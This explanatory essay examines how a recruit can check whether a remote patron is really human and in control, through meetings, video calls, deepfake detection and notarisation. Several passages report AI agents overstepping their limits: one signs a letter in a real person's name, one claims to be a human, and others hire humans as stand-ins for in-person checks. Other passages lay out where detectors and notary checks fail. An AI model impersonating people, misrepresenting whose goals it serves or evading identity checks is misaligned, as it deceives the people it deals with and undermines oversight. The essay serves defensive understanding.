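# In-person checks on a patron who may be an AI

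## What a check on a patron is meant to prove

In-person checks on a patron are steps someone can take to find out whether a human is behind an offer of money, work or backing they received remotely. The *patron* makes the offer, and the *recruit* is the person who receives it and then acts on the patron's behalf, knowingly or not. The two may correspond for months without meeting, and the patron may be an AI system, since such systems can now write letters, talk on the phone and spend money.

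Checks on a patron come in two kinds. A patron can pass a *remote check* through documents, messages, voice or video, with nobody attending in person. A *presence check* requires a human to be physically present at a given place and time. Examples are a meeting, a signature before a notary (an official who witnesses signatures), an account opened at a bank counter, and a handover of cash or goods.

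People are interested in presence checks because a written message now proves little about who wrote it. The mathematician Hannah Fry and the software engineer Brendan Maginnis built an AI agent, a program that pursues tasks on its own, and gave it email, social media accounts and a payment card. They told it to report a pothole in London. It sent a complaint, then also wrote to Fry's member of Parliament and signed the letter with Fry's real name, according to Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026).

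An AI can also claim to have a body. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an AI shopkeeper in the company's San Francisco lunchroom that once claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. The technology site The Decoder adds that it claimed to have signed contracts in person at the family's address from "The Simpsons" and told customers it would deliver their orders itself. Anthropic treats the episode as a strange identity crisis, not a scheme. The AI needed only one sentence to make the claim, but a customer who waited at the counter to meet it would have discovered that the claim was false.

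### Dana and Mr Keller

In an invented case, a laboratory technician named Dana receives an email from a man who calls himself Mr Keller and says he is a private donor interested in her field. Over some weeks they exchange emails and speak several times by phone. He then offers her 5,000 dollars a month for work outside her job, and asks her to keep his name out of it because he values his privacy.

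Some donors do give privately and dislike attention. But Dana has never seen Keller, and she wants to know whether he is real before she answers.

Everything she has seen so far fits several explanations. Keller may be who he says he is, a person using a false name, or someone hired to speak for a company or a foreign intelligence service. Or an AI system may be writing the emails and producing the voice, either on a person's instructions or in pursuit of a goal that nobody gave it.

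### False-flag recruitment

If Keller is not the donor he says he is, Dana is facing an old technique called *false-flag recruitment*, in which the patron deceives the recruit about whom they will serve. The *Counterintelligence Glossary* (2014), a collection of terms for US defence counterintelligence staff, gives several definitions. In most of them, the recruit believes they are helping one country's intelligence service but is helping another's. The glossary quotes Duane Clarridge, a former CIA officer, who wrote that the Israelis had often impersonated CIA officers when they tried to recruit Arabs. The FBI has used the same method against suspected spies, with an American officer posing as a foreign power's operative.

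An AI that poses as a human donor falls outside the definitions that mention countries, but it fits a broader one in the same glossary, recruitment "under the guise of working for one entity when actually working for another entity". The CIA's *Spy Speak Glossary* goes further and counts any "deliberate misrepresentation of motives or identity" as a false flag. Dana would believe she was working for a private donor with a donor's motives, but she would be working for something else. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024), a paper on how to tell people from AI systems online, lists AI agents "misrepresenting whose goals they serve" as one of the main forms of deception to reduce.

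The deception has to concern whom the recruit serves. If a real Mr Keller reads and approves emails that an AI drafts for him, the AI is doing a secretary's work. Dana may be annoyed to learn of it, but she was right about who her patron was. An AI may also leave out that it is an AI without having a hostile aim. Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (2026) reports that an agent named Luna, which hired staff for the shop, told applicants it was an AI when they asked but did not always say so at the start.

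Dimmer (1962), in *Observations on the Double Agent*, a CIA journal article, called the unwitting double agent "an extremely rare bird" because it takes manipulative skill of the highest order to make an agent think he serves one side while he damages it. He had in mind agents in contact with two intelligence services at once, which is about the hardest case. False-flag recruiters now attempt easier deceptions. Ukraine's security service, the SSU (2026), reports that it and the police uncovered dozens of false-flag attempts in 2026 alone. Russian operatives phone or message Ukrainians, pose as Ukrainian officers, and send summonses with the forged signatures of senior officials. They then offer to drop the invented criminal case in return for a task, such as following someone, carrying a parcel or setting fire to a military vehicle. In a warning from the year before, the SSU described callers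 who presented such crimes as service to the Ukrainian state.

The SSU's figure covers only the attempts that came to light, so it is weak evidence of how often the method works. The recruiters in these cases are human, but little in the method requires them to have a body. They do nearly all of the work by telephone and message, and they offer proof remotely, in the form of a forged document.

### Existence, identity and control

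Dana's question, whether Keller is real, runs three claims together. A check may support any of them without supporting the others.

- *Existence*: a living human being is there.
- *Identity*: this human being is the person named.
- *Control*: this human being controls the money and makes the decisions.

The existing literature distinguishes evidence that a person exists from evidence of who that person is. Adler and colleagues propose a digital credential that would let its holder show that they are a person without revealing which one. The CIA glossary defines *bona fides* as proof of an officer's or source's claimed identity. Neither such a credential nor bona fides shows who controls a sum of money.

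Suppose Keller agrees to meet. On a Saturday afternoon a man of about sixty sits down opposite Dana in a café, gives his name as Keller and talks easily about their emails. This shows that Keller exists, at least in the sense that some human is taking part in the arrangement. The man's knowledge of the emails ties him to the correspondence, although someone could have briefed him.

Whether the meeting supports the man's identity depends on what else happens there. If he shows a genuine passport and the photograph matches his face, Dana has good evidence that his name is Keller. If he shows nothing, she has learned only that a man answers to the name. Even the passport shows only that he is *a* Mr Keller, not that he has a fortune to give away.

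She learns almost nothing about control from the meeting. A man who owns the money or a man earning 200 dollars for the afternoon could sit in that chair with a genuine passport in the name of Keller.

The second man would be a *stand-in*, a human who attends a presence check in place of the patron. The party he acts for is his *principal*. Both are ordinary ideas in the law of agency. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), a legal paper about AI agents that hire people, gives the example of a landlord, the principal, who authorizes an estate agent. Most people who act for others do so openly and honestly. A stand-in becomes a problem for Dana only when she mistakes him for the patron.

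He may also not know whom he serves. Krook draws on the criminal law's idea of the *innocent agent*, a person whom someone else uses to commit a crime without their knowledge. In an old English case, a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder but not his wife, who didn't know about the poison. The stand-in in the café could be just as ignorant. He might believe that he represents a shy millionaire, in which case Dana could watch his face all afternoon and see no sign of a lie.

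Knowing a person for a long time does not prove who is directing him either. During the Cold War the Stasi, the East German security service, sent "Romeo spies" to court West German secretaries who had access to secret papers. According to Spyscape, a popular website about espionage, several of the women believed that the documents they handed over were going to West German peace groups. These women had met the spies in person and knew they were real people, but were wrong about who was directing the men.

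Dana can't establish who controls the money by testing the man on the spot. If she asks him to raise the payment to 6,000 dollars and he agrees without checking his phone, he may control the money, or he may be a stand-in whose principal decided beforehand to honour whatever he promised. Evidence about control has to come from outside the room, such as the name on the account that pays her or who can stop a payment. The man's attendance should still raise Dana's estimate that her patron is human, by an amount that depends on how easily an AI could have sent someone.

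### Four questions for any check

Because checks differ so much in what they establish, it helps to put the same questions to each of them.

1. *Must a body be there?* Custom and the name of a check are poor guides here. Many procedures that once took place across a desk now have a version by video, and a check that a patron can meet by video is a remote check, whatever people call it. If the answer is no, then passing the check is weak evidence even for existence.

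2. *Must it be one particular body?* Anyone at all can sign for a parcel. Only one person should be able to match the photograph in a passport. Where any body will do, a pass supports existence and stops there. Where the check ties the body to a recorded name, it can support identity as well, as far as the record and the person who compares it are reliable.

3. *Does the law let someone else attend?* People act through lawyers, employees and relatives all the time, and the law often gives such acts full effect. A stand-in with the right papers then passes the check honestly. The check may be sound for its own purpose and yet be no evidence that the principal is the person Dana has in mind, or a person at all. The answer can differ from one jurisdiction to the next.

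4. *What record remains?* A check may leave a signature, a copy of a document, camera footage or a witness, or it may leave nothing except the recruit's memory. It also matters who holds the record, since a file on Dana's own computer is easier to lose or to doubt than one in the hands of somebody with no stake in the matter. Records matter most for control, because a later inquiry can use them to work back from the person who attended to the party who sent them.

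If Keller emails a photograph of a passport, nobody has to be physically present, so the question of whether the law allows a substitute does not arise. Nothing ties the image to the person who sent it. The record is a picture file, which shows only that somebody had a passport or could make an image of one, so Dana would be right to give it little weight.

A check can also be good evidence on one question and poor evidence on another. The café meeting requires someone to be physically present but may leave no record. A bank transfer can be made without meeting anyone, yet it leaves a trail that an investigator can follow for years.

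### The strong and the weak form of the limit

AI systems do not have human bodies, which suggests that presence checks set a hard limit on what an AI patron can do. This idea has two forms that are easy to confuse.

In the *strong form*, an AI cannot pass a presence check. Adler and colleagues stated the reasoning most clearly in August 2024, when they wrote that "AI systems cannot convincingly mimic people offline". They concluded that an institution that makes applicants appear in person, or that inspects a physical document, can issue credentials that only people can obtain.

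In the *weak form*, an AI cannot pass a presence check without involving a human. The reason for falling back on this version comes from Krook, who argues that fairly simple AI agents can already act in the physical world by hiring people through online labour platforms and using their hands, cars and senses. One platform, RentAHuman, exists to let AI agents hire humans, and has listed attending an in-person meeting among its tasks. Krook also notes that its operation and funding are opaque and that some users call it a scam, so the listing is better evidence that the idea is circulating than that the service is dependable. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, found the same division of labour in some shops and cafés, where AI agents make all the decisions and human employees do the physical work.

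Part of the disagreement is about what "pass" means. If only whoever stood at the counter can pass, then a stand-in passes and the AI never does. The strong form is then true but of little use to Dana, who wants to know about her patron, not the stand-in. If passing means getting what the check was guarding, in this case Dana's trust, then an AI that gained her trust through a stand-in would refute the strong form.

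Adler and colleagues want to stop one operator from running many false accounts, so their scheme allows each person at most one credential from a given issuer. An operator who wanted a thousand credentials from that issuer would have to find a thousand people, which makes bulk fraud harder. But an AI that wanted to convince Dana would need only one person to stand in for it for an afternoon.

The weak form is much harder to refute, partly because it is close to true by definition. If a check needs a human body, an AI that passes it must have found someone to supply one. A machine that people took for a human at close range would be a counterexample. Even without such a machine, the weak form can be true and still protect nobody. The law or the institution may accept a video link, so that the check doesn't need a body, or the AI may easily involve a human who reveals nothing.

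## Meeting the patron in person, and why a video call does not replace it

The cheapest way for Dana to see Keller is a video call. Until a few years ago, a call was decent evidence that he existed. If the man on the screen answered a question she had just thought of, and his lips moved in time with his voice, he was almost certainly a real person at a camera, because nobody could fake such video in real time. Someone who already knew Keller's face could also tell that it was him. But a call never showed who controlled the money, and neither does a meeting in a café.

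*Deepfakes*, which are pictures, video or sound that AI has generated or altered to pass for real, have undone much of this. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) describes publicly available programs that replace a caller's face during the call, using one public photograph and a consumer graphics card.

In a face swap, a human sits at the camera and the program puts another face on their movements. If Keller appeared to Dana this way, she would be right that a human was there but wrong about which one. Software can also generate the whole figure, with nobody at the camera, and then she would be wrong about both. Dana is also easier to fool than many victims of deepfakes because she has never seen Keller, so almost any plausible face would convince her. An employee who gets a call from a fake version of his boss can compare it with the boss he knows.

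### The Arup fraud and its successors

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British design firm, received an email from someone claiming to be the chief financial officer at the UK head office. The sender invited him to a group video conference about confidential transactions. There he saw deepfakes of the officer and other colleagues and put aside his initial suspicions (Prakash, 2024, *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm*). According to The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million*, the supposed officer spent most of the meeting giving instructions for transfers and then ended it in a hurry. Within a week the employee had made 15 transfers, totaling HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million), to five local bank accounts. He discovered the fraud when he checked with the head office.

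This case is a poor example of a live face swap, although Firc and colleagues cite it to show that such swaps are a real threat. The police concluded that the fraudsters had made the video beforehand from public clips of the officer, according to the Hong Kong Government's *Combating frauds involving deepfake*, a written reply to the legislature in June 2024. The employee and the fraudsters did not interact in the meeting, and the remaining instructions came by instant message. One unexpected question might have exposed the recording. Tyler Chan, a senior inspector in the police's cybercrime bureau, told The Standard that nobody asked one because subordinates generally don't interrupt their superiors and the fraudsters leave as soon as they have given their orders. Officers also mentioned one-to-one video conferences with staff, so there may have been some live exchange outside the group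 meeting.

More recent fraudsters seem able to hold a conversation. US prosecutors allege that between July 2024 and February 2026 three people used AI to mimic chief executives' voices or faces in calls with employees, according to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026). The supposed executive then referred the employee to a lawyer at a large international firm, whom the fraudsters also impersonated. The companies lost more than 129 million dollars. In February 2026 the Italian bank Fideuram sent about 95 million euros abroad after a similar approach, and has recovered part of the money. il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026) describes a WhatsApp message in the name of the chief executive of Fideuram's parent company, Intesa Sanpaolo, and an AI copy of a well-known lawyer's voice.

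In both schemes one fake person vouched for another. If Keller offers to put Dana in touch with his lawyer, she should look up the firm's number herself and call that.

Dana's position is most like that of someone dating online. In October 2024 Hong Kong police broke up a syndicate that used deepfakes to court victims online and draw them into cryptocurrency investments. The case involved more than HK$360 million, according to the Hong Kong Government. The victims had presumably never seen the person they thought they were dating, so they had no familiar face to check the video against.

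### How well people and software spot a fake

Most experiments on how well people spot fake video use recorded clips, which are easier to arrange than live calls. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed viewers silent five-second clips of one person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer. Some clips were real, and the others came from seven recent video generators. Viewers recognised 52.6% of the fakes, little better than chance, and 76.0% of the real clips. On two other collections, which consist largely of altered or animated faces, they recognised 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes. The open-source generators took between 3 and 33 minutes to make each clip, so the result does not directly apply to a generated caller who answers in real time.

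*Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) found better detection, with people catching 72% of deepfake videos and recognising 79% of real ones. But they were just as confident when judging the fakes as when judging the real videos. Dana's confidence after a call would therefore be a poor guide to whether she had seen a real person.

People are much better at spotting a human impostor than a deepfake, at least when they know the person being imitated. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake—And Neither Can Your Brain Nor Eyes*, Arisoy, Huq and colleagues (2026) showed participants silent clips of celebrities, deepfakes of them and human look-alikes. Participants took 31.94% of the deepfakes of familiar people for genuine, and recordings of their brain activity and eye movements showed no difference between fake and real. They identified the look-alikes with 95.24% accuracy. This helps Dana little,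 because a man who comes to a café claiming to be Keller doesn't have to resemble anybody.

Detection software does well on the kinds of fake it was trained on and often fails on newer ones. Researchers commonly score a detector by its *AUC*, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine video. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Shykula and colleagues ran nine detectors that scored between 0.76 and 0.94 on a collection of face swaps and animated faces, but only between 0.44 and 0.70 on newly generated clips. Commercial products have done better, but none reached 90% accuracy on deepfakes shared on social media in 2024, as *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports.

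Voice detectors have the same weakness. In one benchmark, nine of 11 downloadable systems scored between 48% and 63%, and one of those nine labelled every clip as fake, according to *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026). That paper promotes a commercial detector, but the scores come from another company's test.

A live call is easier to check than a clip because the person checking can ask the caller to do something. Firc and colleagues tested this in 108 sessions with six volunteers, who appeared with their own faces in 36 sessions and behind a swapped face in 72. Each volunteer held still for two seconds, then performed random actions such as turning the head, smiling or covering the mouth. The detector's AUC was 0.878 while they held still and 0.988 for all the actions combined.

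Turning or leaning the head raised the score somewhat against both face-swap programs, although with six volunteers that could be chance. Covering part of the face lowered it from 0.91 to 0.84 against a program set up to handle objects in front of the face. The common advice to have a caller wave a hand in front of their face may therefore be out of date, and asking them to turn sideways seems better. Fakes also responded more slowly, but typically by less than a second, which Dana would not notice by eye. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025) reached 82.5% accuracy with another live method, tracking where the caller looks, but this may wrongly flag people with a squint.

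Bayes's theorem gives a rough idea of how much such tests should change Dana's belief. Suppose she thinks the face in the call is equally likely to be genuine or fake. If it passes, the odds that it is genuine are the share of genuine faces that pass divided by the share of fakes that pass. For the viewers that Shykula and colleagues tested, those shares were 76.0% and 47.4%, which gives odds of about 1.6 to 1.

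| Who judges the video | Fakes that pass | Genuine videos that pass | Chance it is genuine after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewers tested by Shykula and colleagues | 47.4% | 76.0% | 62% |
| Viewers in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* | 28% | 79% | 74% |
| The full gesture system of Firc and colleagues | 2.8% | 88.9% | 97% |

The last figure is less reassuring than it looks, because it comes from six volunteers and two programs and concerns only whether the face is the caller's own. A stand-in who calls from home, shows his real face and reads out answers written by an AI would pass every test in the table, and he would pass a better detector too. Better detection would restore some of a video call's value as proof that the patron exists, but it would not help show who is in control.

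### Why employers are asking people to come in

Employers face a version of Dana's problem when they need to know who is applying for a job. In a survey of 3,000 job candidates by the research firm Gartner (2025), 6% admitted that they had posed as someone else in an interview or had someone pose as them. Gartner also predicts that one in four candidate profiles worldwide will be fake by 2028, though it sells advice on the subject. Cisco, McKinsey and Google have brought back face-to-face interviews to counter cheating and impersonation, according to SHRM, the US association for human resources professionals. Okoone's *AI-enabled cheating in virtual interviews drives a return to in-person hiring* cites a Gartner survey in which 72.4% of recruiting leaders leaned towards in-person interviews for the same reason.

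Candidates do not seem to resent in-person interviews. In Gartner's research, 62% said they would be more likely to apply if the employer required one. In another Gartner survey, only half of candidates trusted that the jobs they were applying for were legitimate, so part of the appeal may be that an interview in an office lets them check the employer too. An honest Keller would have a similar reason to accept a meeting, since it is one of the few ways he can distinguish himself from a fake.

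In July 2025 the FBI advised US companies to require in-person meetings with remote hires, because North Korean IT workers were taking remote jobs under false identities with help from people in the United States. "When possible", it recommends an in-person drug test or fingerprinting to verify the person's identity and location. If a company has to rely on video, the FBI suggests asking to see an unobscured background and the view from the window, and questioning the person about the place where they claim to be. It also suggests the hand wave that Firc and colleagues' results put in doubt.

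More important for Dana, the FBI also tells companies to keep images of the people they interview and compare them with whoever turns up later, because sometimes one person passes the interview and another does the job. It says the services provided by North Korean workers' helpers include attending virtual interviews for them, and a deepfake detector would not catch those helpers.

*North Korean Remote IT Worker Fraud*, by Fisch, Junck and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, is less strict about meetings. It recommends at least one in-person verification before employment "and/or" AI-detection tools in video interviews. Relying on the tools alone is hard to defend for a job with access to anything valuable, because they perform poorly on new fakes and cannot recognise a human substitute.

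Dana has less leverage than Cisco because a company can turn one applicant away and interview the next, while she has only one offer. She can still make the meeting a condition of starting work. Keller may withdraw the offer in response, but she risks losing nothing else.

### How to run a meeting

Dana should choose the place and time herself. If Keller proposes a hotel bar three weeks from now, anyone acting for him has three weeks to find and brief a stand-in. She could instead agree on a city and a day, and name the exact place that morning. Short notice does not rule out a stand-in, but it limits the patron to people who are already available there. It also inconveniences an honest donor, so she may have to give him somewhat more notice.

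The café from the earlier example is a weak venue because a meeting there leaves no record. An office building is better if its reception checks visitors' identity documents and logs their names. Dana could ask a lawyer to lend her a meeting room in such a building. She should find out beforehand whether the reception checks documents, because a log in which visitors can write any name adds almost nothing. The building's managers may not show her the log, but investigators could ask for it later.

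Dana should also look at the document herself, in the room. She can compare the picture with the man's face and check that the name matches the one on the account that will pay her. Fisch and colleagues similarly recommend that employers check bank details against all the other identity documents. Dana will probably miss a good forgery, so someone experienced in checking documents, perhaps on the lawyer's staff, should examine it too. A genuine passport is stronger evidence if Keller has used the name on it since his first email, because a substitute the patron found later would have the same name only by luck. However, the patron could have found the man first and used his name from the start.

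If Dana openly asked to keep a picture from an earlier video call, she can compare it with the man who arrives. A mismatch is a serious warning, but a match is weaker evidence because a face-swap program can copy a real man's face from a photograph.

A second meeting some weeks later, again at short notice, tests whether the same man comes back. Someone hired for an afternoon may have moved away, taken other work or lost interest, and sending a different man would expose the scheme. Dana should write down what the first man looked like and what they discussed soon after they meet. But a second meeting cannot expose a stand-in whom the patron keeps on a retainer, just as long acquaintance did not expose the Stasi's Romeo spies.

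Dana's safety comes before these checks. She is meeting a stranger whose motives she doubts, and the careful arrangements may make her feel safer than she is. She should meet him in the daytime with other people nearby, travel there and back on her own, and tell someone where she is and when she will call. A colleague can come along and act as a second witness. She should refuse to move elsewhere, and she has no reason to hand over her own passport. If the patron has threatened her or asked for something that looks criminal, she should skip the meeting and go to the police.

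Keller may also refuse to meet. One refusal proves little, because he could be ill, abroad, or as private as he claims. Dana can make the request easier to accept by offering to travel to his city, or by suggesting that he show his documents to a lawyer who confirms his identity to her and keeps the details confidential. If he turns down every arrangement, including those that protect his privacy, his wish for privacy no longer explains his refusals well. She should then decide about the money knowing that she has only remote checks to rely on.

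### Recruits who never ask

All this assumes that the recruit wants to know whether the patron is a person. In July 2024, journalists from several European outlets invented a recruit who mainly asked about money. OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’* (2024) describes him as Valeri Ivanov, a 26-year-old Russian-speaking Estonian who worked part-time as a land surveyor. A reporter playing Ivanov contacted a Telegram account that had advertised for helpers on a channel with 550,000 subscribers and ties to the Wagner mercenary group. The account was called "Privet Bot", but a real person appeared to be writing most of the replies.

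The recruiter asked for Ivanov's name, date of birth and location, and then for proof of identity. The reporter sent a fake document scan. The recruiter gave no name in return, proposed no meeting, and offered nothing else that the recruit could check. He asked about military experience and offered 10,000 dollars or more per mission for attacks on military equipment, to be paid in cryptocurrency afterwards. The first task he set was to practise with a firebomb and send a video.

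Ivanov was an invention, so his failure to ask for a meeting is no evidence about real recruits, but the exchange does show that this recruiter was ready to hand out tasks without one. The reporters showed the transcript to officials from five security agencies in four countries, and four of them said it closely resembled cases they knew. A source in a German agency said that low-level agents often do not know whether they work for organised crime or a secret service. Some real recruits did act. OCCRP reports that young men whom recruiters had reached on Telegram spied on a NATO air base and vandalised an Estonian military complex, and that a Latvian court convicted them of espionage.

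Officials described the same pattern in 2025. Dominic Murphy, a commander in London's Metropolitan Police, said in September that foreign intelligence services were recruiting a growing number of "proxies", and German police warned the public not to become a "disposable agent". *The Russian Neo-Nazi Behind A Shadowy GRU Recruitment Campaign* (Belovodyev, 2025) describes how a reporter tested a recruitment account linked to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, by filling in its questionnaire. He got a reply within three minutes, and the recruiter soon asked him to find and photograph Ukrainian fuel trucks in the port of Riga. When the reporter asked about pay, the recruiter swore at him, told him there were dozens like him in the city, and ended the conversation.

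The false-flag cases that Ukraine's security service reported in 2026 also relied on phone calls, messages and forged papers. Some recruits may have gone on to meet a handler, but none of these accounts establishes how many. They do show that a recruiter can assign someone a task, and sometimes get them to commit a crime, by phone.

Requests for a meeting are even less of an obstacle to these recruiters because they work in bulk. Indrek Kannik, who directs an Estonian defence research centre, told OCCRP that mass recruitment through social media has a low success rate but costs next to nothing. A patron who writes to a thousand people can drop everyone who asks to meet and continue with the rest. An AI that could write all the letters itself would have even less reason to send someone to a meeting. Dana's insistence on meeting protects her, but it limits the patron only if most other people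 on the list insist too, or if the task involves an institution that requires someone to appear in person whether or not the recruit asks.

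## Signing before a notary

Every US state requires anyone who wants a document notarised to appear before a notary, a rule lawyers call *personal appearance*, according to the National Notary Association's guide of the same name. Dana can use this rule by asking Keller to sign their agreement before a notary. But most states now let a signer appear by video, and even a notary who meets Keller in person checks less than many people assume.

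### In the notary's office

Suppose Keller agrees and visits a notary in California. The California Secretary of State's *Notary Public Handbook* (2025) says he must be physically in front of the notary, and a video image does not count. The notary cannot certify a signature on a document that arrives by post, even if she knows the sender. The National Notary Association reports that most lawsuits against notaries concern signers who were not there. In one case, an employee forged his parent's signature on a deed, got his boss to notarise it, and then took out a large loan on the property.

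Next Keller proves who he is. He can use a California driving licence or a US passport if it is current or was issued within the past five years. He can also use a valid foreign passport if it contains a photograph, a physical description, a signature and a number. If he has no documents and would find it very hard to get any, two people who know him can show their own documents and swear to his identity. One is enough if the notary knows that person. No witness may have a financial interest in what he signs.

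Notaries, however, are not document examiners. Only half of US jurisdictions require any training, and most states cap notaries' fees at 5 to 10 dollars, according to the National Notary Association's *How Notary laws have changed (and grown) in the past 25 years* (2026). California requires a six-hour course, an exam and a background check, but a good forgery could still get past a notary there.

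The notary should also consider whether Keller is willing. *Remote Electronic Notarization*, a page by the National Association of Secretaries of State, says that one purpose of notarisation is to ensure that signers know what they are signing and do so voluntarily. A California notary has to speak with Keller directly, without an interpreter. The conversation may reveal that a signer is confused or under threat, but it is unlikely to expose a stand-in, who can be calm, well paid and willing.

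For an *acknowledgment*, Keller may sign the document beforehand and only has to confirm to the notary that he did. For a *jurat*, he swears that the contents are true and signs while the notary watches. Dana should prefer a jurat, because she can ask for a sentence stating that the money is Keller's own and that he is acting for nobody else. A stand-in could not truthfully swear to that, whether he knows the patron is an AI or sincerely believes he is helping a shy millionaire, although in the second case he might happily sign an ordinary agreement.

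The notary then completes a certificate, which she signs under penalty of perjury if the act is an acknowledgment. She also records the act in a journal. The entry includes the date and time, the kind of document, Keller's signature and the number of his identity document. For a power of attorney or a document affecting real property, Keller also leaves a thumbprint. Any member of the public can request a copy of an entry by giving the parties' names, the type of document and the month. The notary must reply within 15 business days and may charge at most 30 cents a page.

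Dana can therefore confirm the notarisation without relying on the paper Keller sends her. She should find the notary's contact details herself, for the same reason she should look up the number of Keller's lawyer. In some other states, the notary may not keep a journal. Virginia, for instance, required only electronic notaries to keep one until July 2026, when it extended the requirement to all notaries, according to *Virginia's New Deed Fraud Prevention Legislation*, a summary by the law firm Sands Anderson.

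### What the certificate proves

California's certificates carry a printed notice that the notary verifies only the signer's identity, "and not the truthfulness, accuracy, or validity of that document". If the agreement describes Keller as a retired shipowner with 4 million dollars to give away, the notary has no duty to check that description. She does not trace the money or ask who gives him instructions. She may even notarise a document in a language she can't read.

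In the standard acknowledgment, the notary records only that the signer acknowledged signing in an "authorized capacity". The phrase is easy to misread as confirmation that he holds a particular position, such as director of the Keller Foundation, but California does not let its notaries certify that.

An in-person notarisation is thus good evidence that Keller exists and fairly good evidence of his name, but no evidence that he is the one in control. A stand-in can pass without lying by signing in his own name and showing his own passport. Notarisation still gives Dana more than the café meeting did, because a neutral official has tied a real man's name to the agreement, and she knows whom to pursue first if the patron breaks it.

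### Notarisation by video

In *remote online notarisation*, the signer and the notary meet by live video and sign electronically. This legally counts as personal appearance, but for Dana's purposes it is a remote check.

The National Notary Association's *Digitally Disguised* (2024) describes the usual identity steps. Keller photographs both sides of his driving licence or his passport and uploads the pictures to an online platform. The platform sends them to a specialist company that judges whether the document is authentic, a step called *credential analysis*. He then answers questions drawn from his credit history and other records, such as what his mortgage balance was at the end of last month, or which of five addresses has no connection with him. Most states require four correct answers out of five within two minutes. Many platforms also analyse a selfie to test whether a live person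 is at the camera.

Virginia's quiz has at least five questions and a pass mark of 80%, and someone who fails may try twice more within 48 hours, according to the Secretary of the Commonwealth. With five questions and five possible answers to each, a person who guesses at random has about a 0.7% chance of passing, or 2% over three attempts. Someone who already knows the answers is a greater danger. The National Notary Association points out that a vindictive spouse or sibling could supply them from off camera, and a stranger with stolen records might do the same.

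Keller and the notary then see and hear each other live. She compares him with his document, considers whether he is signing willingly, watches him sign, and adds her electronic signature, seal and certificate. Most states let her skip the document analysis and the quiz if she knows him personally. The Code of Virginia defines this as familiarity from enough contact over time to "dispel any reasonable uncertainty" about his identity.

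The notary or the platform normally records the session. In Montana, the recording must capture the required statements by both people, according to the Montana Secretary of State's *What technology standards apply to remote notarization?*. Alabama requires a clear image of the signing and of any identity document, and the notary must keep the recording for seven years. A video notarisation can therefore leave a fuller record than one in an office, which usually leaves no pictures. However, if the face on the screen was a deepfake, the recording shows somebody else's face instead of the signer's.

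The quiz is an obstacle for a patron who has invented Keller, because an invented man has no mortgage or old addresses to ask about. The patron would have to steal a real person's identity or recruit someone to stand in. A stand-in who joined from home with his own passport and answered questions about his own life would pass every step, even if an AI had told him what to sign.

### Where a signer may appear by video

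As of August 2026, 47 states and the District of Columbia had a law allowing remote notarisation, according to NASS. Virginia passed the first in 2011, and 22 states had one when the pandemic began. North Carolina has a law but has not yet approved a permanent platform. The National Notary Association's *New Notary Laws* notes that the state has extended its temporary pandemic rules until July 2027, or until it approves its first. In Georgia, a bill to authorise remote notarisation failed in 2026, according to the Metro Atlanta Chamber's *2026 Sine Die Report* (2026).

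California is among the 47, but its own notaries cannot yet notarise by video. The California Legislature's *CA SB696*, which became law in 2023, makes them wait until the Secretary of State finishes the necessary computer system or until January 1, 2030, whichever comes first, and the Secretary can ask for more time. Another law, from September 2026, settled details such as exams and platform fees but left the wait in place, according to CalMatters' *AB 1977* (2026).

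Californians can still appear before a notary by video. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1977 (Irwin)* (2026), an analysis of that later law, explains that California recognises notarisations from other states, including those done by video. Keller could sit in Los Angeles and appear on screen before a notary in Virginia. If Dana wants him to appear in person, she has to ask for that specifically, since "notarised" covers both in-person and video appearances.

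A federal bill, the SECURE Notarization Act, would let notaries in every state notarise documents by video in interstate commerce, set minimum standards, and require states to recognise one another's notarisations (U.S. Congress, *Securing and Enabling Commerce Using Remote and Electronic Notarization Act of 2025*, 2025). Members introduced it in the House in March 2025 and in the Senate that May. Both versions were still in committee on July 1, 2026, according to the Pennsylvania Association of Notaries' *July 1 2026 Bill Tracking Report* (2026).

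Notaries in civil-law countries do much more than check a signature. In Germany the notary is a trained lawyer who explains the deed to the parties and reads it aloud before they approve and sign it. This procedure is required for contracts to sell land and for founding a limited company. Since August 2022 founders have been able to set up a company by video, using the electronic chip in their identity documents, but the reform did not cover land sales. A buyer of land may still send a representative, so a German notary can follow the law without ever meeting the buyer.

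Louisiana, whose law has French and Spanish roots, has a similar instrument called the *authentic act*, which the parties sign before a notary and two witnesses. According to the Pennsylvania Association of Notaries, Louisiana's legislature asked the state's law institute in spring 2026 to draft rules for executing such acts by video.

### Deepfakes and the rules since 2024

When *Digitally Disguised* came out in 2024, the National Notary Association knew of no attempt to use a deepfake in a real remote notarisation, but it considered one feasible. It noted that a notary who recognises an old client skips the document analysis and the quiz, so a good copy of the client's face and voice could be enough to pass the identity check.

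The association suggested that states stop accepting personal knowledge as proof of identity in video sessions, as California will under its future rules. It also advised notaries to agree on a secret word with the signer beforehand and to ask people on screen to wave or clap, although later tests have cast doubt on hand gestures. Its "fail-safe solution" was to meet the signer in person. No state requires notaries to work by video, so any notary can insist on a physical meeting.

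States have since tightened some rules, mostly because of fraudsters who sell houses they don't own. The Alabama Legislature's *Alabama Property Protection Act of 2026* (2026), in force since October 1, requires a notary to refuse a remote act if the signer's image "appears to be artificially generated" or the signer seems to be acting under duress. The rule about images helps only if the notary notices the fake, and viewers in the experiment by Shykula and colleagues recognised barely half of the newest fakes.

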